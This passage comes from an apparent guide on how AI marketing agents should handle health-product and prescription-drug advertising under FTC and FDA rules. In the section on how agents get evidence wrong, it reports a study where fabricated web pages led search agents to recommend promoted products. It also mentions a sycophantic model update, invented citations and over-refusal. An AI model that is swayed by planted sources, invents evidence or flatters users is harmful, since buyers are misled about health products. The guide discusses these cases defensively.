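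Since the argument centered on materiality and the breadth of the ban, the ruling may do little to clarify when an advertiser needs a clinical trial. If Quincy wins, an agent should not treat the win as approval of the company's evidence.

### Where the standard stands now

The 2022 guidance remains in place. Xlear, which sells a sinus product, asked a federal court in Utah to declare that the FTC Act doesn't require advertisers to have evidence for their claims, or at least doesn't require randomized trials. The judge dismissed the suit in 2026 because the FTC had no case pending against Xlear and the guidance doesn't compel anyone to do anything. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) note in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* that the court did not decide whether the FTC has the authority it asserts. They expect a company to raise the question again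 when defending itself against the agency.

The FTC's current leaders still apply the basic standard. In April 2026 the agency accused TruHeight of making unsupported claims. The supplement company had run advertisements such as "Help your child grow taller!" Ferguson and Meador, the two commissioners who voted on the case, faulted the company in their statement for relying on a single study that it had sponsored. TruHeight stands by its studies and says that placebo-controlled trials are hard to run in children because their diet and sleep vary so much. The company settled, and the FTC has since finalized an order requiring it and its two principals to pay $750,000.

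TruHeight might have lost under the 1998 guidance too. A lawyer quoted in NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026) saw the problem as bold, quantified claims based on a study whose results were too weak to support them. An agent would need most of the checks below whichever side is right about the guidance.

Private lawsuits are a separate reason for caution. In 2026, a California court gave final approval to about $90 million in settlements over joint-health claims for the drink Joint Juice. *After 12 years, Joint Juice litigation ends with $90M in settlements* (Stern, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warns that having some kind of evidence may not be enough in court.

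An agent should assume that a claim of a health benefit needs support from a randomized trial. If an advertiser thinks an exception applies, someone qualified in the field should decide whether it does, and the agent should keep a record of the reasons.

### A procedure for the agent

The agent can turn the standard into five steps, which it repeats for every claim on its list.

1. **Obtain the study.** The agent needs the full report, and ideally the protocol, the plan that researchers write before they start. A press release or a supplier's summary won't do. If nobody can produce the report, the agent should treat the claim as unsupported.
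2. **Match it to the claim.** It writes down the product, dose, population and outcome from the study next to those in the advertisement, and notes any differences. It should also note how long the study lasted, since a six-week trial can't support a promise of lasting results.
3. **Read the between-group result.** The relevant number is the difference between the people who took the product and those who didn't. Many reports also give the change within the product group, which is usually more flattering.
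4. **Check for selective analysis.** The agent compares the results in the report with the outcomes the researchers said in advance they would measure. It looks for missing outcomes, unplanned subgroups and participants who dropped out of the analysis.
5. **Record the source beside the sentence.** The record should identify the study and the page or table containing the result. If the agent or an editor later changes "helps you fall asleep" to "knocks you out in minutes", someone has to check the new wording against the same page.

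FTC staff want someone with suitable expertise to judge whether a study is well designed and its data properly analyzed, and they encourage advertisers to consult an independent expert. The agent's checks don't replace that review, but they can save the expert time by finding obvious failures and collecting the documents. The agent is also well suited to the tedious work of repeating these checks for every variant of every advertisement.

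### A worked example

In an invented trial of a sleep supplement, the average time participants take to fall asleep drops by 20 minutes in the supplement group and 14 minutes in the placebo group. The difference is 6 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from -1 to 13. The interval is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. The seller wants the headline "Fall asleep 20 minutes faster".

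The evidence doesn't support the headline because people on the placebo also improved, by 14 minutes. Some may have improved because they expected to sleep better, and others because they joined the trial during an unusually bad month and then returned to normal. The same things presumably happened in the supplement group, so the best estimate of the supplement's own effect is 6 minutes, less than a third of the advertised figure.

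The claim "Fall asleep 6 minutes faster" fails too. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with the supplement helping people fall asleep 13 minutes faster, having no effect, or making them take a minute longer. The trial doesn't prove that the supplement is useless, but the seller needs evidence that the claim is true, and this trial does not supply it.

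A bigger trial might support the claim. With four times as many participants, the confidence interval would be about half as wide. If the difference were still 6 minutes, the interval would run from roughly 2.5 to 9.5 minutes and exclude zero. The seller would also have to show that the benefit was large enough to matter to consumers, which FTC staff require. Sleep researchers might reasonably disagree about whether 6 minutes is enough.

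Now suppose the seller gives the agent the trial data and asks it to "find something we can use". The agent tests 20 subgroups and discovers that women over 50 fell asleep 15 minutes faster than similar women on placebo, a statistically significant result. If the supplement does nothing, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

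1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Some false positives would make the supplement look harmful, and the seller would ignore those, but the chance of at least one in the supplement's favor is still about 40%. Real subgroups also overlap, since a woman over 50 belongs to both "women" and "over 50", so the tests wouldn't be fully independent and the exact figures would change. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each subgroup would have to pass at 0.25%.

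FTC staff describe a similar problem in a trial of a brain-stimulation device for depression. The researchers used eight measures, found a benefit on one, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 34%. The staff think the company can't rely on the one good result.

Kelley Drye objects that a ban on post hoc analysis could discourage discoveries, noting that penicillin and Viagra began with incidental findings. But the staff accept that such findings may suggest what to study next. The seller in this example could run a new trial in women over 50 and advertise the result if it held up.

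The table lists other sentences an agent might propose from the same trial.

| Proposed sentence | Why the trial doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| "Fall asleep 20 minutes faster" | It includes the 14 minutes that people also gained on placebo. |
| "Fall asleep 6 minutes faster" | The interval includes zero. |
| "Clinically tested for faster sleep" | Readers will assume that the test succeeded. |
| "May help you fall asleep faster" | "May" does not tell readers how weak the evidence is. |
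| "Women over 50 fall asleep 15 minutes faster" | The result comes from one of 20 unplanned tests. |

The headline would still be misleading if it gave both averages. "20 minutes faster, compared with 14 on placebo" is accurate, but most readers would conclude that the supplement works.

### How agents get the evidence wrong

A language model can invent a citation with plausible authors, a real journal and a convincing title. Software can catch many of these by looking up each study in a database before anyone sees the draft. A real study cited for an invented finding is harder to catch, because the lookup succeeds and a reviewer who sees a genuine title may not read further. The record should therefore point to a particular page or table, and a person or a separate program should open it to check the finding.

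Agents can also treat an abstract as proof, because abstracts are easy to find and the full report may be behind a paywall. The abstract of the invented sleep trial could truthfully state that participants taking the supplement "fell asleep significantly faster than at baseline" but leave out the comparison with placebo. FTC staff give an example of a seller who relies on several abstracts to claim that a nutrient aids memory. Without the full studies, the seller can't know whether the researchers used a comparable formulation or found a significant difference between the groups.

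Agents that search the web may also find planted evidence. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on requests for recommendations, a quarter of them about health and the rest about finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers put fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service among real search results, and a model judge decided whether each agent's answer recommended it. Across the four subjects, one model never recommended the promoted product or service, while the most easily fooled model did so in nearly a third of cases. The researchers assumed that the planted pages would appear in the search results, so these rates don't show how often agents are fooled in ordinary searches.

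In one experiment, agents were more likely to endorse a product when several different sources seemed to agree on it, while repeating the same source made little difference. An agent researching supplements is vulnerable to this because a dozen websites praising a herb may all depend on one supplier's brochure. The agent should trace each statement back to a study and count studies rather than web pages. Instructions to distrust suspicious sources helped in the experiment but did not solve the problem. For health claims, an operator could also restrict the agent to citing documents that a qualified person has approved.

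### Tools that write claims for their appeal

Some AI tools help companies choose claims before anyone has checked the evidence. Claim Advisor, which researchers at Procter & Gamble and the University of Cincinnati built, can search a company's existing claims, write new ones and predict which ones consumers will prefer. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which consumers saw small sets of claims and picked the best and worst in each. Human experts wrote the first 30 claims, and 20% of them scored as highly appealing. That share rose to 33% for the next 30, which Claim Advisor wrote using the first round's results, and to 100% for the 30 in a third round.

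The test measured only the claims' appeal, not whether they were true or whether the company had evidence for them, so the perfect score in the third round is not evidence that anyone could lawfully publish them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that new claims need technical tests and legal review. They also observe that consumers put too much trust in phrases like "clinically proven". A system that learns from consumers' choices could easily learn to use such phrases even when no trial supports them.

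Claim Advisor's search function is more useful for checking evidence. It draws partly on a log of claims that the company's lawyers have approved, each with an identifier that leads to the supporting documents. The researchers suggest reusing these claims for similar versions of a product. For a health product, the agent would first have to confirm that the new version has the same ingredients and dose as the one studied.

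In the traditional process the researchers describe, a company tests claims with consumers and then investigates the evidence for the most popular ones. By then the marketing team may be attached to "Fall asleep 20 minutes faster", and a scientist who objects delays the launch. A company using an agent for health products could easily reverse the order and ask consumers to choose only among claims it can already support.

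## Deciding whether to write, rewrite, ask or refuse

Once a marketing agent has identified the product, listed the claims and checked the evidence, it must decide whether to write the advertisement as asked, rewrite part of it, ask for missing information, or refuse. One bad claim seldom justifies refusing the whole advertisement, since a seller can still lawfully advertise a sleep supplement that had a disappointing trial. But selling a semaglutide capsule as a supplement is unlawful however the advertisement is worded.

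### Matching the response to the defect

The agent should look for the most serious defects first, so that it doesn't polish an advertisement that nobody can lawfully run.

1. Can the seller lawfully sell and advertise this product at all? If not, the agent should refuse to write the advertisement and give the reason. The semaglutide capsule fails here because of its ingredient. The diabetes capsules from earlier pass, because the agent can advertise them without mentioning diabetes.
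2. Does the request call for invented evidence or invented people? The agent should refuse that part and offer something true in its place. If a seller wants a quotation from a happy customer who doesn't exist, the agent can write an email inviting real customers to leave reviews.
3. Are facts or studies missing? The agent should ask for them. In the meantime it can draft the advertisement without the claim that depends on them.
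4. Does the wording go further than the evidence? If the evidence is good, the agent should rewrite the claim to match it.

If the agent finds none of these defects, it should write what the user asked for, without adding warnings that the law doesn't require. Declining a request that the agent could have met lawfully and truthfully is over-refusal.

An agent may need to handle parts of the same sentence differently. For the earlier request, "Doctor-formulated support for healthy blood sugar, without the side effects of metformin", it would ask which doctor formulated the product and leave out the blood-sugar claim until the seller supplied a suitable trial. It would permanently drop the comparison with metformin, because that is a disease claim.

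The agent should ask about facts rather than motives. In its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models never to ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intention is unclear and nothing else rules the request out, the model should assume the best and help. Asking sellers whether they are trying to mislead people is a poor test anyway, because a dishonest seller will say no. The agent can instead ask how many milligrams are in each capsule and compare the answer with the label. OpenAI also encourages models to start work while they wait for a reply, so the agent could begin by drafting the advertisement without the disputed claim.

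If a seller writes "we know it does nothing, just make it sound medical", the agent should refuse rather than look for milder wording. OpenAI tells models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would have given someone else the same help.

### What developers' documents require

The rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their models and customers contain little about advertising. An agent built on one of these models therefore has to work out how general rules about deception, health and the law apply to a headline.

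OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the instructions of the operator (which it calls the developer), then those of the user. By default, a model should not mislead users or third parties, including people who see an advertisement. But this rule ranks low enough that an operator or user can override it with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI wants models to follow operators "without trying to police the truth". It warns that customers who use the output to mislead others may be violating its usage policies.

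"Say our capsules reverse diabetes" is an explicit instruction, so the rule against lying may not stop the model from following it. Two higher-ranking rules should, since one requires the model to operate within applicable law and the other forbids it to help with illicit behavior. OpenAI gives no example of a false health advertisement under either. Selling sugar pills as insulin would obviously break these rules, but without information about the FTC's standards, a model might write "Fall asleep 20 minutes faster" without flagging a problem.

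In the closest example, a user asks for a classified advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn and tells the model to exclude white people. In the response OpenAI approves, the model tells the user it can't include a racial exclusion and supplies the rest of the advertisement.

Those rules come from the October 2025 edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request to advertise a cure that doesn't exist contains such a premise.

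OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" by customers but do not require evidence for advertising claims. The version in force since November 20 also prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in medicine, among other areas, without human review. This rule covers steps that materially affect a person's safety, which would include publishing "you can stop taking insulin", although OpenAI may have been thinking of decisions about individual patients. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) addresses marketing more directly and bans "generating false reviews or testimonials".

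Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, and follow even unexplained instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

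Operators may not use Claude to violate consumer-protection laws against its users. People who see an advertisement are not usually users of the agent that wrote it, so this rule doesn't protect them directly. Askell and colleagues also set a broader standard that Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf.

The two companies' honesty rules help less here. Anthropic's cover Claude's sincere assertions, which don't include persuasive writing a user has requested. For both companies' models, the main objection to a false advertisement is therefore that it is harmful or illegal, not that the model would be lying. The model has to recognize that a claim is harmful or illegal before the rules make any difference. Anthropic supplements the constitution with guidelines that often contain knowledge Claude would otherwise lack. An operator can do the same by putting the relevant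 FDA and FTC rules in the agent's standing instructions.

Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, forbids customers from producing misleading medical information or fake reviews. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health when the purpose is to deceive. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent to deceive, so a sincere seller who relies on a bad study could comply with Google's rule and still break the law.

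A published rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy. A sycophantic marketing agent might propose a careful rewrite and then abandon it as soon as the seller complained.

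### The case for refusing

An agent that refused every request containing an unlawful or unsupported claim would be easy to build and audit, and would avoid two problems with rewriting.

The agent often can't verify the evidence. A seller can upload a forged report, or a genuine report about somebody else's product, and the agent can't visit the laboratory. But human copywriters can't repeat a trial either, and the legal duty to hold evidence falls on the advertiser. The agent can leave out a claim until it has the full report, then compare the report with the published version and any public registration of the trial. Some of the most dangerous claims don't require the agent to verify evidence. For example, a supplement seller may not advertise a cure for diabetes no matter how good the study looks.

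The remaining uncertainty should count for more when a mistake could injure someone. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best for the whole group. Suppose 1,000 sellers upload studies to support "helps you fall asleep", and 50 of the studies are forgeries. If the agent writes the claim for all of them, some buyers will waste their money, but refusing everyone would also turn away 950 honest sellers.

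An agent may be asked to claim that a home device can tell whether chest pain is a heart attack. Even if only one in 1,000 such claims relied on forged documents, someone who trusted that device could die. The agent should therefore not use the claim until a qualified person has confirmed both the evidence and the FDA's authorization.

Rewriting a claim may also teach sellers to imply what they cannot lawfully state. If a seller asks for "reverses diabetes" and the agent suggests "supports healthy blood sugar", the seller now has a phrase that looks lawful but would still make the disease claim if it appeared beside a picture of a glucose meter.

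Softening the verb doesn't fix the claim if buyers would still believe that the capsules treat diabetes. The agent should first offer copy that doesn't mention blood sugar at all. Refusing to help wouldn't keep the milder phrase from the seller, who could find similar wording in the FDA's guide or on a competitor's bottle.

The argument does justify a limit on how many versions the agent offers. If the seller rejects each one and asks for something that "diabetics will understand", further rewriting would amount to improving a plan to make an unlawful claim. OpenAI forbids its models from improving users' plans for illicit behavior. At that point, the agent should stop suggesting health claims and offer to write only about details such as the ingredients and price.

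### The case for rewriting

People can learn useful things about their health from truthful advertising. In 1984 Kellogg began advertising a possible link between high-fiber diets and a lower risk of some cancers. Ippolito and Mathios, two economists at the FTC, found in *Information, Advertising and Health Choices* (1990) that people ate more high-fiber cereal after this kind of advertising began, even though the science had been public for years.

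The Kellogg campaign is an awkward precedent for an agent, because the FDA's rules at the time treated a disease claim on food as a drug claim. An agent that strictly followed the law would have refused to write it. Congress has since allowed food companies to make authorized health claims, and an agent that avoids every mention of disease would deprive buyers of those too. Buyers benefit only if the claim is true, though, and "Fall asleep 20 minutes faster" doesn't help them if the trial doesn't support it.

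Over-refusal may also send sellers to less careful tools. If an agent refuses to write "relieves headache pain" for ibuprofen, the seller can switch in seconds to another tool, which may offer "ends migraines forever". Askell and colleagues treat excessive caution as a problem comparable to the risk of causing harm.

It's uncertain how many sellers would switch, and some would leave even if the agent offered a rewrite, because they want the unlawful claim. The risk of losing them can't justify writing it, since the same reasoning would excuse any harmful act that someone else was willing to perform. The argument is most persuasive for requests like the ibuprofen line, where the seller wanted something lawful and the refusal protected nobody.

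Rewriting is therefore the better default when the product is legal and the agent can say something true about it. The arguments for refusal are good reasons to hold the rewrite to a strict standard.

### When a rewrite is compliant

A compliant rewrite has to change what a reasonable consumer would believe, so the agent should judge it by its net impression. "May help reverse diabetes" fails because readers would still believe that the capsules might treat the disease. The agent should list the claims in its own version and check them against the evidence, as it did for the seller's, because new wording can easily introduce a claim that nobody requested. For example, if the agent replaces "cures insomnia" with "gentle, natural sleep support", the new phrase also implies that the product is safe.

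The agent also has to tell the user about the change. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to deliver a weaker version of a task while pretending otherwise, or to substitute a different task without being asked. So a marketing agent should present its rewrite as a proposal, with a short note explaining the change, because a seller who doesn't know why a word was removed may put it back. For example, the agent could write, "I removed 'guaranteed' because the trials show an average benefit, not a benefit for every user."

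The agent might not be able to attach such a note when another program calls it. For instance, OpenAI tells the model to translate without comment or correction when software requests only a translation. A company could submit "reverses diabetes" and get the same claim back in Spanish. An operator that translates health advertisements automatically should check the claims before translation and give the agent a separate field for warnings.

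Finally, the headline, images and other parts of the advertisement must not restore a claim that the agent removed. This can happen by accident when several models work on one campaign. If the text model drops "reverse diabetes" but the image model still receives the seller's original brief, it may draw a glucose meter and bring the claim back. The agent should therefore send the revised brief to every later step, and review the finished advertisement and the page it links to.

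### Three worked exchanges

The products and trials in these examples are invented.

The owner of the diabetes capsules asks for a Facebook advertisement with the headline "Reverse your diabetes naturally". According to the label, the product is a supplement called Daily Cinnamon, with 500 mg of Ceylon cinnamon in each capsule. The agent says it can't write this headline and briefly explains why. It offers to write about the ingredient instead and asks whether the company has a human trial of this product.

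The owner suggests "supports healthy blood sugar" and sends a supplier's brochure about a study in mice. The agent leaves the phrase out because the company has no human evidence. The owner then asks it to add "sugar-free" and to show the advertisement to people interested in diabetes. "Sugar-free" may be true, but to that audience it would hint at the claim the agent has just removed. The agent declines both and suggests a general audience of supplement buyers. Its final copy is plain:

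> Daily Cinnamon. 500 mg of Ceylon cinnamon in every capsule. 60 capsules per bottle.

Before handing over the advertisement, the agent opens the product page and finds a banner that still reads "Reverse diabetes". It tells the owner not to run the advertisement until someone removes the banner.

In the second exchange, the maker of a creatine powder has good evidence but words its claim carelessly. The maker ran two randomized trials of the powder in healthy adults who lifted weights three times a week. Over 12 weeks, people who took 5 g a day increased their leg strength by 8 percentage points more than people on placebo (95% confidence interval 4 to 12). The maker wants the line "Scientifically guaranteed to make anyone stronger!"

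The agent already has the full reports and the label, so it doesn't need to ask anything, and refusing would be over-refusal. But an average benefit doesn't guarantee a result for each buyer, and the trials didn't include "anyone". They also didn't test creatine in people who never exercise. The agent writes:

> Stronger legs start with training. 5 g of our creatine a day helps healthy adults who lift weights gain more leg strength.*

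The agent explains the changes in two sentences and links the asterisk to the FDA disclaimer because the copy will also appear on the product page. The maker had attached before-and-after photographs of a man's stomach. The trials measured strength rather than appearance, so the agent asks for a picture of someone lifting weights instead.

The third request comes through an operator that sells joint supplements. The operator's standing instructions to the agent are to use short sentences, avoid naming competitors, ignore FDA and FTC rules, and never discuss legal problems with staff. An employee asks for two headlines about a glucosamine capsule, one of which should mention arthritis.

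The agent follows the instructions about style and competitors. It doesn't follow the order to ignore the law, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets an operator's instructions override its limits on unlawful or harmful help. The order not to discuss legal problems is less clear-cut. A company may have good reasons to send such questions to its lawyers, so the agent can keep its explanation short. But it can't let the employee believe that it has met the whole request. Askell and colleagues want Claude always to tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't give the reason. The agent says that it can't include arthritis and supplies two headlines:

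> Glucosamine. 1,500 mg a day.

> Two capsules. Once a day.

It doesn't report the company to the FDA. OpenAI specifically rules out models acting as enforcers of the law on their own initiative.

The agent should also distinguish an order to "ignore FDA and FTC rules" from instructions that only look suspicious. "Leave the FDA disclaimer out of your drafts" might mean that the company wants to hide the disclaimer, or that its page template adds it automatically. The agent can follow that instruction while drafting and mention that the finished page needs the disclaimer. The order to ignore the rules has no comparable innocent explanation. If this agent could also publish advertisements, it should publish nothing until someone with authority withdraws the order.

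### Agents that publish unattended

An agent that publishes without human review should require more certainty before using a claim than one that drafts for a person. The person reading the draft can catch a bad claim before it misleads anyone.

A simple calculation shows how much more. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is unlawful, *B* the benefit of running it if it is lawful, and *L* the loss from running it if it isn't. Publishing is worthwhile only if:

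(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

If the loss from publishing an unlawful claim is 99 times the benefit of publishing a lawful one, the agent should publish only when *p*, the probability that the claim is unlawful, is below 1%. If a reviewer catches 80% of unlawful claims and approves all the lawful ones, the expected loss falls to a fifth, and the agent can submit a draft for review when *p* is below about 4.8%.

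These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *p* precisely for a new headline. They also depend on the reviewer reading the drafts. A reviewer who approves every draft catches no errors, so the threshold falls back to 1%. The later section on auditing covers how to make human sign-off effective.

Errors that no one reviews do more harm at scale. An agent that misjudges one variant in 50 would publish 20 unlawful advertisements in a campaign of 1,000. Deleting them the next morning wouldn't help a customer who had already stopped taking insulin because of one.

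Askell and colleagues give another reason for a stricter threshold. They hold Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes without instruction than for actions someone requested, and for harm it causes directly than for harm that happens through someone else's free choice. A person who publishes an agent's draft makes such a choice. An agent that invents a health claim during an overnight test and publishes it has acted without instruction and misled buyers directly.

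OpenAI tells models to agree with the user on the limits of an autonomous task, including permitted actions, costs and when to pause for approval. It also prefers actions they can easily reverse. For a marketing agent, those limits should include the exact wording of each approved claim and the permitted audiences. The agent could then test colors, layouts and prices overnight without testing new medical claims.

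Automated systems often give the agent no way to ask a question. When software will use the output directly, OpenAI generally wants the model to proceed despite some ambiguity. If the model has to refuse but the required format doesn't allow it, the model should break the format and refuse in plain text. A carelessly built advertising system could then publish "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a headline. To prevent this, the operator should provide a "hold" option that stops publication and sends the request to a person.

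| Situation | Agent drafts for a person | Agent publishes unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Approved claim in its approved wording | Write it | Publish after checking the assembled advertisement |
| Approved claim in new wording | Write it and point out the change | Hold |
| Missing study | Ask, and draft without the claim | Use an approved version without the claim, or hold |
| Possible disease claim | Offer safer wording and explain the doubt | Hold |
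| Invented evidence or person | Leave it out and offer a truthful alternative | Hold and alert the operator |
| Product that the seller cannot lawfully sell | Refuse | Refuse and alert the operator |

Holding an advertisement disrupts a business, especially a small one with nobody on duty at the weekend. An operator can limit the disruption by approving several versions of each claim in advance, including one that makes no health claim. If a new headline is held on Friday night, the agent can keep running the old one until Monday.

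## Writing about prescription and compounded drugs

Federal rules restrict what prescription drug advertisements may claim and usually require them to include certain information. An agent writing these advertisements has to add information about risks that the user didn't ask for and might prefer to leave out. A supplement seller can simply name an ingredient, as the owner of the cinnamon capsules finally did.

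The main rule is 21 CFR 202.1, the FDA's regulation on prescription drug advertising. What it requires depends first on the kind of advertisement.

A product-claim advertisement names a drug and says what it treats or how well it works. FDA's *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024) explains that these advertisements must present benefits and risks in balance.

A reminder advertisement names a drug but gives no use, dosage recommendation or other representation about it, according to FDA's *Advertising Drugs*. A pen printed with a brand name, for example, needs no risk information because it makes no claim. The regulation doesn't allow reminder advertisements for drugs with a boxed warning, the most serious kind of warning on a label. Ozempic and Wegovy have a boxed warning about thyroid tumors, so an agent can't avoid the risk rules by advertising only their names.

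A help-seeking advertisement describes a condition and encourages people to see a doctor, without naming or hinting at a drug. "Snoring and tired all day? Ask your doctor about sleep apnea" would qualify. The FTC, not the FDA, regulates these ads.

An agent can accidentally change what kind of advertisement it is making. If an image model puts a bathroom scale beside the name of a weight-loss drug, the image shows what the drug is for. A help-seeking advertisement that uses a drug's familiar colors may identify the drug without naming it.

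### Approved uses and fair balance

A company may advertise a drug only for its indications, the uses on its FDA-approved label. Doctors can prescribe it for other, off-label uses, but the company can't promote those uses to consumers. Ozempic and Wegovy both contain semaglutide, but the FDA approved Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and not for weight loss, so "Lose weight with Ozempic" is an off-label claim. The agent therefore has to check which uses are approved for the brand, not just the ingredient.

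A company can also suggest an off-label use without stating it. In May 2026 the FDA objected to emails to doctors about Sucraid, which treats a rare enzyme deficiency. The emails included a question about patients with "unresolved IBS-like symptoms", which the agency took as promoting the drug for irritable bowel syndrome, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. An agent that tests subject lines for clicks could easily choose the same wording, since irritable bowel syndrome is far more common than the deficiency. FDA's *OPDP Regulatory Information* lists guidance on sharing scientific information about unapproved uses with health care providers, but that guidance doesn't apply to consumer advertisements.

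A prescription drug advertisement must present risks and benefits comparably, a requirement called fair balance. Under the regulation reproduced in OMB.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement can fail if it presents effectiveness in "greater scope, depth, or detail" than required without balancing this with side effects and contraindications (the circumstances in which someone should not take the drug). The regulation sets no ratio of words, and layout also matters. In March 2026, the FDA objected to the website for Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal, which displayed the drug's benefits openly but put the safety information under a heading that visitors had to click. An AI agent that builds web pages might choose that layout because it looks tidy.

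### Where the risk information goes

A print advertisement must include a "brief summary" of the drug's side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. The summary generally covers every risk on the label and often runs to several pages. Promotional labeling, such as a brochure, must come with the full prescribing information instead.

Television and radio advertisements must include a "major statement" of the most important risks, but can leave out the brief summary if they make "adequate provision" for people to get the full labeling elsewhere. Companies usually do this by giving a website and a toll-free number, mentioning a print advertisement and telling people to ask their doctor. This option has existed since 1969, but companies had no practical way to use it until the FDA explained how in 1997, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard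 for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026; "DTC" means direct-to-consumer).

FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) added a rule that the major statement must be clear, conspicuous and neutral. It sets five standards.

1. The wording is easy for consumers to understand.
2. The audio is at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advertisement in volume, articulation and pace.
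3. On television, viewers hear the risks and read them on screen at the same time. The text must repeat either the full narration or its key phrases word for word.
4. The on-screen text is large enough, and stays up long enough, to read easily.
5. Nothing else in the sound or pictures is likely to interfere with understanding.

An agent that uses separate models for voice, captions and video can easily break the third and fifth standards. A caption model may paraphrase the narration to save space, and a video model may show its most engaging footage while the narrator reads the risks. People made a similar mistake in a 2026 advertisement for Brukinsa, a leukemia drug. The major statement played at the emotional high point, while a woman crossed a narrow bridge and enjoyed a day out with a friend. The FDA objected that these scenes were too distracting.

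Companies must also submit promotional material for approved drugs to the FDA, on Form FDA 2253, when they first publish it. The agency found that the Lucemyra website and an ImmunityBio podcast had not been submitted as required. An agent that publishes new variants overnight could break this rule even if every variant is accurate, so it should send each one to whoever handles the filings before publishing it.

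### The crackdown that began in September 2025

On September 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the health department to make sure consumer drug ads are transparent and accurate. The same day, the administration announced more enforcement, closer oversight of social media and a plan to end adequate provision. The FDA also said it would use AI to look for violations.

FDA's public list, *Untitled Letters*, shows 52 untitled letters with that date. The agency sent five in all of 2024. In *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (2026), Levy and Koblitz, two lawyers who write for FDA Law Blog, counted another 21 by late July 2026. OPDP is the Office of Prescription Drug Promotion, the FDA office that reviews these advertisements. Levy and Koblitz suspect that some of the letters were "filler" to meet an internal quota.

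Most of the FDA's warning letters about drug promotion have concerned websites, although television advertising has attracted most of the political attention. The Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies, counted 296 FDA letters about promotional material between September 9, 2025, and September 30, 2026. Of the 212 that were warning letters, 201 concerned branded websites, Rijo (2026) reports in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*. Fifty-two letters named television advertisements, and 48 of those were untitled letters. The group has an interest in making television look safer, but its count suggests that an agent writing web pages for drugs is working in the medium the FDA scrutinizes most.

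### The plan to end adequate provision

The proposed rule, "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", would require every broadcast advertisement to include the full brief summary. The administration's regulatory agenda, released on July 3, 2026, scheduled the proposal for December. As of December 5 the FDA appears not to have published it, so advertisers can still use adequate provision. Publication wouldn't change this immediately, because the FDA would still have to take public comments for 60 to 90 days and then issue a final rule.

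The health department calls adequate provision a "loophole" that lets companies withhold vital safety information, and argues that closing it would protect public health and prevent deception. Many viewers presumably never open the website, so they learn about the risks only from the major statement.

The practical objection is length. If a brief summary has 1,500 words and an actor reads 150 a minute, the risks alone take ten minutes. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) point out in *Coming Soon* that the FDA once recommended that brief summaries for consumers cover only the most important risks, because people would understand them better. That advice was for print, where readers can take their time. A ten-minute list read aloud would be harder to absorb, and a viewer might remember less from it than from today's one-minute version.

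The constitutional objection is that the rule would ban advertising that the First Amendment protects. Zywicki (2026), in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, notes that the Supreme Court extended this protection to commercial speech 50 years ago in a case about advertising drug prices. He quotes the FDA's expectation that the rule would cause "a decrease or cessation of product advertising".

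Much would depend on whether a court treated the rule as a disclosure requirement or as a restriction on speech. Courts usually let the government require factual disclosures in advertising unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome. To restrict truthful advertising, the government must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. The government can argue that companies may still say whatever they could before. Opponents of the rule can reply that companies won't advertise on air if the required disclosures stretch an ad to ten minutes.

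The objections would be much weaker if the FDA accepted a short, readable summary for broadcast, but Latham & Watkins note that it hasn't said what form it would require. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to social media. The consumer group Public Citizen doubts that any disclosure would be enough. In July it asked the FDA to ban these advertisements entirely, as nearly all other developed countries do, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*.

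An agent should follow the current regulation. Its operator can prepare for a possible rule change by storing the major statement and the brief summary as separate, approved blocks of text, so that either can be updated without rebuilding every script.

### Three letters from 2026

Most of the objections in the FDA's 2026 letters about drug advertisements concern net impression, even though the companies often had a source for each sentence. The letters give the agency's opinion, and a court might not agree with all of it. An agent can still learn from them which details a reviewer is likely to notice.

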